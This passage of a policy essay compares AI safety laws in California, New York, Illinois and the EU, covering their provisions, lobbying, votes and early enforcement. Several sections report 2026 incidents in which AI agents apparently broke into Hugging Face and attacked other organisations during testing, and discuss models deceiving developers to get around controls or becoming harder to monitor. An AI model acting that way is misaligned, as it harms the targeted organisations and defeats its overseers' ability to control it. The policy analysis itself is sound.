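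ChatGPT is a plausible cause, though Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out others. If it was the cause, officials changed their minds without a disaster, just as Congress took up cloning without one. But they may not have been thinking about catastrophe. Large majorities expected more surveillance (83%) and more misinformation (69%) by 2050. A question on the likelihood of a war between great powers was about as close as the survey's main findings came to mass death, and 24% answered "don't know", one of the highest rates for any question. About 72% favoured rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair, but that phrase covers both a biased hiring tool and a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

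Many of the officials did not feel ready to act on these views. Only 30% said they knew enough to make decisions about AI, while 52% said they did not. Most also thought they were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, which gave them little reason to study the subject.

Outsiders can try to interest legislators in AI. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), the political scientists Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff worked with an AI policy organisation to email more than 7,000 American state legislators. Each legislator received, at random, a story about AI, expert information or, for comparison, a general message about the organisation. Legislators engaged more with the stories and expert information than with the general message, and about as much with stories as with expert information.

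This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a survey, because the legislators were randomly assigned messages and did not know they were in an experiment. But following a link takes a few seconds, a member of staff may have done it, and the emails concerned AI policy in general, so the result doesn't show whether a vivid account of extinction would win a legislator's vote or just their curiosity. Campaigners are acting as though persuasion works. ControlAI, which wants to prohibit superintelligence, says it has given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff, though this figure doesn't show how many legislators it has reached because it counts members and staff together. The group has lobbied British parliamentarians in the same way.

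### What voters think and what they vote on

In an AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, the Associated Press reports. A legislator might still safely ignore that majority, because people have opinions on hundreds of subjects but vote based on only a few. Salience, meaning how much an issue affects how people vote, is what matters to a legislator seeking re-election, and a poll that only asks for opinions does not measure it.

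The best evidence so far that AI has become salient in the United States comes from the November elections. According to Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice, which they read as an apparent mandate to deal with AI. But because the question combined AI with data centres, a voter angry about a data centre's effect on the electricity bill and a voter afraid of human extinction would have given the same answer, though they want different laws. Voters who said the issue was important may also have cared more about prices or immigration. An incoming committee chair could reasonably conclude from the poll that voters want something done about AI, but not that they want audits of frontier models.

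British evidence suggests that extinction accounts for little of the pressure. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act and ranked the harms on an index. Environmental damage scored highest at 100, job losses scored 58, and human extinction scored lowest at 14. (The scores are relative, so 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act.) More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, so they were not indifferent to the subject. Americans may respond differently, and the trial took place before the incidents of summer 2026 provided concrete examples of loss of control.

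### Whether extinction warnings crowd out other harms

Critics argue that talk of extinction from AI distracts people from its present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), using three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, a source of present harms or a benefit, and then said how worried they were about different risks.

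The catastrophic headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. They worried more about present harms than about catastrophe whichever headlines they had read. For public opinion, this is good evidence against the critics, at least in the short run, though reading a few headlines is much less exposure than years of news coverage.

The Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI and surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries, is the source of a claim that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years while warnings multiplied. This is compatible with warnings raising concern, since reading one can raise a person's concern briefly while average concern falls for other reasons, such as growing familiarity with chatbots. A comparison over time also depends on asking similar people the same question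 in both years, and even a real fall would not show that the warnings caused it. A real fall would be a problem for campaigners who expect repeated warnings to build lasting concern, but it would not support the critics, whose claim is about present harms.

One issue may crowd out another more easily in a legislature than in a person's mind. People can apparently take on a new worry without worrying less about others, but a committee has a fixed number of hours. At the June 2025 hearing, each member had five minutes, most of which went to China, chips and electricity, leaving too little time for loss of control.

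## State frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

While Congress held hearings on catastrophic AI risk, three states passed binding laws on it. California's legislature passed a strict bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a milder one in 2025. New York's law followed in December 2025 and Illinois's in July 2026. All three legislatures voted before AI agents broke into another company's computers in the summer of 2026, so they were not reacting to a disaster.

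### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, little more than a year after ChatGPT came out. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, as well as versions fine-tuned, or trained further, for more than $10 million. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A model acting with little supervision could also cause a critical harm by doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

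Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol describing how it would test the model, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run and of every copy it controlled. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to identify customers buying enough computation to train a covered model.

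The attorney general could sue a developer whose violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum would be $10 million and then $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, and a court order even if nobody had been hurt.

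Much of the dispute was about models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so that anyone can run and alter a copy. The shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control, though opponents objected that nobody could shut down published copies. But a developer also had to take reasonable care that altered copies would not cause critical harm, and a court would have judged whether it had done so only after harm occurred. Because a company cannot recall weights it has published, this gave developers a real reason not to publish them, which supporters of the bill might have intended.

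### The lobbying and the veto

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, supported the bill, as did Elon Musk and more than a hundred employees of AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged a veto, including Ro Khanna, who a year later raised with Jack Clark the idea of mandatory outside verification.

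Despite the opposition, the Assembly passed the final text by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The legislature had not overridden a veto in more than four decades.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave two main reasons for vetoing the bill. First, he argued that it selected models by cost and computation, which could create a false sense of security if smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. Second, he argued that it ignored how people used a model and applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large system performed them. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do. He also disagreed with those who saw no problem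 to solve, and wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur".

California's chamber of commerce thanked Governor Newsom for vetoing SB 1047 and said the bill would have stifled innovation (CalChamber, 2024). Senator Wiener's office replied that voluntary commitments are unenforceable and Congress was paralysed, so the companies now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi argued that the veto message made the bill sound harsher than it was, since most of the required safeguards amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it.

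Newsom's first reason looks weak in hindsight, because the law he signed a year later uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and also does not consider how people use a model. The law drops nearly all the provisions of the vetoed bill that could have stopped a release or cost a developer a large sum. Still, the veto delayed legislation by a year rather than quietly ending the effort.

### The expert report and SB 53

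On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that leading researchers would help the state design a better alternative, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). One of them was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047, which made it hard for the bill's opponents to dismiss the group as alarmist. The group's report, published in June 2025, took no position on particular bills, but recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders be able to assess models, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that companies report incidents. It also advised against relying on computation alone to decide which models a law should cover.

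Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, around those recommendations, and its opening findings cite the report (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The California Legislature's floor analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists three advocacy groups as sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

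| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, plus costly fine-tuned versions | Over 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning; most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm to prevent | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage in some cases | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
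| Safety plan | Must be adequate to meet a duty of reasonable care | Must cover ten listed topics; the developer chooses the standards and must follow them |
| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | No prohibition |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down before it starts training | No duty |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
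| Customers of large computing clusters | Cluster operator must identify them | No duty |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation |
| Changing the compute threshold | A state agency could do it by regulation | A state department may only recommend changes to the legislature |

A large developer such as OpenAI must publish its framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it every year. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. About every three months, it must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally, including unreleased ones. It may not make false or misleading statements about any of this, and it must give safety staff an anonymous way to raise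 concerns. Smaller frontier developers have a few of the same duties, but the civil penalties apply only to large ones.

The definition of a reportable incident is much narrower than in SB 1047. A developer that loses control of a model must report it if somebody dies or is injured. If nobody is hurt, the incident is reportable only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe, or caused damage on the scale in the table. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into another company in 2026, so whether California could have demanded a report depends on how one reads "deceptive". SB 1047 seems to fit that incident much better, because it would have covered a model that acted on its own, other than at a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

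### New York weakens its bill after passing it

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025, while California was still amending SB 53. The version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) resembled SB 1047 but left out its shutdown duty and audits. It prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, gave them 72 hours to report incidents, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also covered models made by distillation, a cheaper method that trains a model on a frontier model's output, if the computation cost over $5 million.

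Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, but only after its sponsors had agreed to change it, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* explains. She signed a second bill making the agreed changes on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). It replaced the whole article with one that follows California's law closely, often word for word. The new article dropped the ban on unreasonably risky deployment and the rule on distilled models, and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

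Some provisions of the replacement were at least as strong as the original's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* kept the 72-hour deadline, though with California's narrow definition of an incident. It also created an office in the Department of Financial Services, which large developers must fund, and barred them from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The office can write regulations and consider further reporting requirements without going back to the legislature. Collingridge recommended this kind of flexibility, which California's law lacks.

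In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, called the result a win "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". When Bores ran for Congress, he became the first target of a political fund financed by AI investors and executives. Under the incentive account, this kind of opposition should deter legislators. It did not deter Bores, though it may have influenced other legislators.

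### Illinois adds an audit

Earlier drafts of the California and New York laws included independent audits. A California State Assembly committee amended SB 53 to require them from 2030, when it expected there would be enough auditors, but the final law left them out. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says advocates had pushed for audits and lost twice.

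In February 2026, Illinois legislators had two quite different bills to choose from. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced by Senator Bill Cunningham, would have shielded a developer from liability for critical harms if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), introduced by Senator Mary Edly-Allen, followed California in requiring frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties. The legislature adopted her approach in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026.

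From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The developer must hand over unredacted versions of what it publishes, and the audit report must address whether the developer has substantially complied, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

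Lawyers disagree about which parts of the Illinois law take effect before 2028. MultiState says most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists only the disclosure and whistleblower rules for that date and dates the framework requirement to 2028, when the audits begin.

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the audit checks companies against their own standards. It does not test whether a model is safe, so an auditor could approve a company that had promised very little and done it. The audit is still useful because without it the public has only the company's word that it follows its framework, but its value depends heavily on the framework being good.

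It is also unclear who would be qualified to carry out audits. Two Californian bills addressed this. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about them. Under the original version of SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, the state would approve private organisations to certify AI systems, and a certificate would help a developer defend itself in court if someone was injured. This would give developers a reason to volunteer for scrutiny, which SB 53 does not. But certifiers might compete for customers by being lenient, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis, and a certificate that meant little would then make it harder for an injured person to win a case.

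### Why these states acted

All three states have Democratic governors and large Democratic majorities in both chambers, and none needs the equivalent of 60 votes in the US Senate. That made it easier to pass a law but does not explain why anyone did. About a dozen other states also had Democratic governors and legislatures when Illinois became only the third to act. Nor was the subject especially partisan. Two of the senators who sponsored the RAISE Act were Republicans, and SB 315 passed the Illinois House by 110 to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Illinois SB 315 Heads to Governor*. (Varona (2026), in *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*, confirms that the House was unanimous.)

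Individual legislators seem to have mattered more. Each state had at least one persistent advocate of the kind Wilson's theory requires. Wiener tried again the year after losing, and Bores has a master's degree in computer science. They could also get their bills heard, which members of Congress who worry about AI often cannot. The later states had much less drafting to do, since Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538* defines catastrophic risk in almost the same words as California's law. That fits Birkland's account, because by 2026 legislators could use a proposal that two governors had already signed.

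Congress's inaction helped state AI laws pass, because state legislators could not tell worried constituents that Washington was dealing with the issue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes California as filling a gap left by a stalled federal debate. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) makes the same point about New York, where Hochul signed the bill a week after President Trump ordered an effort to override state AI laws.

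Geography may explain some of the difference between the states. Newsom boasted in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, so a strict law would have imposed costs on local employers and taxpayers. Illinois has few frontier developers, if any, so its legislators could regulate companies whose staff and shareholders mostly vote elsewhere. Companies cannot easily avoid such laws by moving, because the laws cover companies that serve customers in the state, wherever they are based. Dougherty (2026) reports that legislators estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, and Davis Wright Tremaine considers their rules a de facto national standard.

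### Did the laws pass because they ask so little?

A sceptic could argue that the three laws prove nothing, because legislators will pass any safety law that places little burden on companies. This objection is largely fair. According to SB 53, the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, so for them the law mainly makes an existing practice mandatory, while requiring the same of competitors that had not adopted it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, according to the Daily Herald, and Anthropic says in a statement in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* that it was the first AI lab to back it. The fines are also small. A company only counts as large in California if its revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue.

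The explanation implies that stricter bills should get fewer votes, but the votes do not support this. SB 1047 passed the California Senate by 30 to 9, and the much weaker SB 53 passed by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Assembly gave the milder bill more support. In one vote, 59 members favoured SB 53, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), compared with 48 for SB 1047, though 48 was still a clear majority. New York's legislature also passed the stronger version of its bill first, and the law with the extra audit duty passed one chamber with no votes against it.

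In both California and New York, the governor insisted on weaker requirements than the legislature had passed. This may be because a governor can be blamed personally if a famous company moves to Texas, while a legislator shares the blame with a hundred colleagues. Some legislators may also have voted for SB 1047 because they expected a veto, which would let them take credit for a strict law without having to live with it. The votes don't show whether legislators acted out of conviction or calculation. But hundreds of them voted to put conditions on AI, which is evidence against the claim that legislators only ignore AI or try to suppress it. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, defended the bill by saying that governments had made cars and air travel trustworthy "not by banning the technology and not by taking a hands-off approach".

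It is not yet clear whether the laws would survive a determined attempt to remove them, because companies that helped shape a mild law have little reason to fight it.

### Disclosure against liability and shutdown

Some critics think even disclosure rules came too early. The chamber of commerce said work on AI regulation was in its infancy, and Li had warned that SB 1047 would hurt academics and small developers who build on other people's models. Li's objection applies much less to SB 53, which puts its main duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue. Without naming Collingridge, Brookings presents transparency as the answer to his dilemma, because it lets the state collect evidence now and regulate more strictly later without freezing anything in the meantime.

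Critics on the other side reply that disclosure prevents a catastrophe only if somebody acts on what is disclosed. If a developer reported honestly that its next model might help an amateur make a pathogen, and its framework allowed the release, SB 53 would give California no power to stop the release. The law also rewards vagueness, because a developer can be fined for breaking a strict promise in its framework but not for leaving that promise out. A developer that has made such a promise may also drop it later, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

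Liability avoids this problem, because a court can decide that a company's own standard was too low. Its weakness is the underdeterrence that Jonathan Wiener described, which is an argument for duties that apply before any harm occurs. SB 1047 had several such duties. The shutdown requirement got the most attention but was perhaps not the most valuable. Being able to switch off every copy a developer controls helps when an agent misbehaves inside the company, but not when a copy has been stolen or published. The ban on unreasonably risky releases would have constrained developers more, but both governors' final texts leave it out.

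Enforcement has hardly begun, and only California's law was in force during 2026. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI said it had complied, and the dispute was about what a sentence in the framework meant. Outsiders will find most other violations hard to spot, because incident reports and assessments of internal use are exempt from California's public records law. California's emergency services office must publish anonymised summaries of incidents starting in January 2027, and New York's first equivalent is not due until 2028.

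## The European Union's AI Act and its postponements

The European Union passed the AI Act in 2024, setting binding rules for the most capable models before any American state did and giving its regulator the power to take a model off the market. In 2026 it postponed a large part of the Act but left those rules in place.

### How a law about uses came to cover models

The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. As *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) explains, the proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. A system was high-risk if it served as a safety component in a product that already needed outside inspection, such as a lift, or if it performed one of a list of sensitive tasks, such as screening job applicants. Most other systems, such as spam filters, were subject to few or no requirements. This approach works for a system with one purpose, but a general-purpose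 model can do thousands of tasks, and its developer may not know what customers will use it for.

The Future of Life Institute had pointed out this gap by August 2021, according to its own account in Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*. France proposed extending the Act to general-purpose models in 2022, but the subject stayed technical until ChatGPT appeared that November. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted amendments that would have required developers of foundation models (then the term for large general-purpose models) to assess and reduce risks before selling the models.

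By the autumn, negotiators were working on a graduated scheme with stricter duties for more powerful models. In November France, Germany and Italy came out against it, under pressure from their own AI companies, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* describes a code of conduct under which developers would publish technical data sheets and the results of bias studies. Euractiv (2023) reported that the three would introduce sanctions only after systematic breaches of the code and a formal analysis of what had gone wrong. A Parliament official described the proposal to Euractiv as "a declaration of war."

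Germany, France and Italy argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. This view is reasonable for a hiring tool, but it applies poorly to a model that could help someone design a pathogen, because the danger is much the same whichever product contains the model.

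Self-interest explains France's change of mind better. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, connects it with Mistral, a French AI company that raised €105 million in June 2023. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and formerly President Emmanuel Macron's secretary of state for digital affairs, warned that the Act "could kill Mistral" if compliance cost too much. In Wilson's terms, rules that would have imposed their costs mainly on American companies now threatened a French one. The French government also wanted Europe to have an alternative to American models.

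According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), the Commission then offered a compromise that kept a weaker version of the graduated approach, and Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 9 December 2023. Parliament passed the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

### What developers of the most capable models must do

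The compromise created a class of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training took more than 10^25 operations. An American bill to ban superintelligence uses the same figure. The Commission can add a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. It can also change the threshold without a new law, which no California agency can do under SB 53. Many more models exceed 10^25 now than when negotiators settled on it. At that time probably only a few did, all of them American, which may have made the compromise easier for France to accept.

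The developer of such a model must notify the Commission. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists four further duties:

- evaluate the model, which includes having testers try to make it misbehave, and document the results
- assess and reduce systemic risks that come from developing, selling or using the model
- report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
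- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack

The developer must also meet the requirements for every general-purpose model: keep technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers who release a model's weights under an open licence are exempt from some of the paperwork, but the European Commission's *Article 53* excludes models with systemic risk from this exemption.

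Most of the detail is in a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, developers should consider four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The chapter also calls for outside evaluators to test the most capable models, a step Article 55 does not mention. A company that declines to sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

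*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes complaints that companies had better access to the drafting than civil society groups did. The code is still far from the arrangement that the three governments wanted in 2023, because legal duties and fines stand behind it. (Mistral signed it two years after O's warning and survived, though the final rules were milder than the ones he had opposed.)

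### Why the prohibitions were easier to agree

The Act also bans some uses of AI. Nobody may use AI for social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unfair treatment. Nobody may collect facial images indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases. Employers and schools may not use AI to read emotions, with limited exceptions, and the police may not use it to predict that someone will commit a crime solely by profiling them. These bans took effect in February 2025, and breaking one can cost a company 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. They suppress particular uses of AI, since no test or audit can make those uses legal, but they do not restrict the underlying technology.

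A ban on social scoring was simpler to write than a safety rule, because legislators did not have to wait for technical standards. It also had few opponents, because few European companies sold social scoring. The exception for live facial recognition in public places supports this second explanation. Governments had a use for the technology, and it was among the hardest points in the final negotiations. The police kept it for specific purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, usually with a judge's permission.

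The pattern recurred in 2026, when the law that delayed other parts of the Act added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Spain had pushed for a prohibition. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Part of it works more like safety regulation, though, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets companies sell a general image generator that could produce such material if they have adequate safeguards against it.

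### What the EU withdrew and what it delayed

The retreat began in 2025, when the Commission withdrew a directive it had proposed in 2022 to help people sue over harm from AI. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement. Later that year Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in applying the AI Act, and the Trump administration lobbied against the Act. Kraus points out that France had questioned the liability directive well before Trump's election, so American pressure cannot be the whole explanation.

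On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the main duties for high-risk systems would have applied. The three institutions took about seven months to agree on them, compared with almost three years for the Act itself. The table gives the dates from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

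| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original prohibitions | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine developers of those models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on sale |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
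| High-risk products, such as medical devices and toys | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The delay also exempts more systems indefinitely. High-risk systems already on sale when the rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a company that launches a recruitment tool during the extra 16 months may never have to comply. Systems for public authorities do not get this indefinite exemption.

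The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies in 2023 to write the standards. A company that meets such a standard can presume that it complies with the Act, and without one it has to work out for itself what "accurate" or "robust" requires. According to the law's recitals on EUR-Lex, keeping the original date would have raised costs by more than it was worth.

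The alternative explanation is that companies and governments wanted lighter rules, and the missing standards gave them a respectable reason to ask for them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the wider Omnibus package as a response to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, with a target of cutting administrative burdens by 25% for all businesses. Several changes had little to do with standards. The Omnibus weakened a duty to make sure staff understand AI and moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime into the EU's separate machinery law. The withdrawal of the liability directive had nothing to do with standards.

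Missing standards explain which duties were postponed better than lobbying by the largest AI companies does. If lobbying had been decisive, legislators would probably have postponed the general-purpose chapter first, since it places its heaviest duties on those companies and the American government supported them. But that chapter already had a working substitute for standards, the code of practice, and legislators kept its dates. They also rejected the Commission's proposal to start the high-risk duties only after it had confirmed that standards or similar tools were available. They set fixed dates instead, so further delays to the standards will not automatically give companies more time.

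But the EU had alternatives to the delay. The Commission could have written common specifications to use in place of the missing standards, or Parliament and the Council could have kept the dates and suspended fines for companies that made an honest attempt to comply. Company experts also help write the standards, so industry was partly responsible for their lateness. Concern about competitiveness probably led the EU to reopen the Act, but so many legislators could support this particular delay because the standards weren't ready.

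### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff.

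The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In the first, the office asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training material. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that the office opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

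By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models attacked three organisations during tests. The Commission questioned both companies about the incidents in October (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026) and again on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She thought the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. It also asked about signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

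Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company.

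### Legislating before a disaster

No AI disaster preceded the Act. ChatGPT drew legislators' attention by showing what the technology could do, much as Dolly the sheep had done for cloning, and the Commission's proposal was already before Parliament and could be amended. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, call the Act a shift from reactive to proactive governance, though they doubt how enforceable it will be. The Act is a stronger example of safety regulation than the American state laws because the regulator can stop a release.

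Because the EU acted early, a duty to report serious incidents already applied when the agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the power to enforce it took effect three weeks later. Parliament and the Council had approved the Omnibus before the attack, so their votes do not show how legislators would treat the Act after such a scare. They might well have approved the same delay, since rules on recruitment software and medical devices would have done little to restrain OpenAI's agents.

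Because the EU acted early, the drafters had to guess what an incident would look like. They wrote the Act mainly for models on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research before release. The incidents of 2026 happened during testing, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers them. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, and people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the Commission could treat the breaches as a failure to do that. But a court could hold that the Act's chapter on general-purpose models does not cover unreleased models.

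In an open letter that Uuk summarises, advocacy groups, two members of Parliament and several researchers point out another weakness of the Act, which is that its most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results. The Commission could do much of that by hiring people. But if a court decides that the Act does not cover unreleased models, the Commission will have to propose an amendment, and governments that wanted lighter rules in 2023 will have a vote on it.

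## The British Parliament and the promised AI bill

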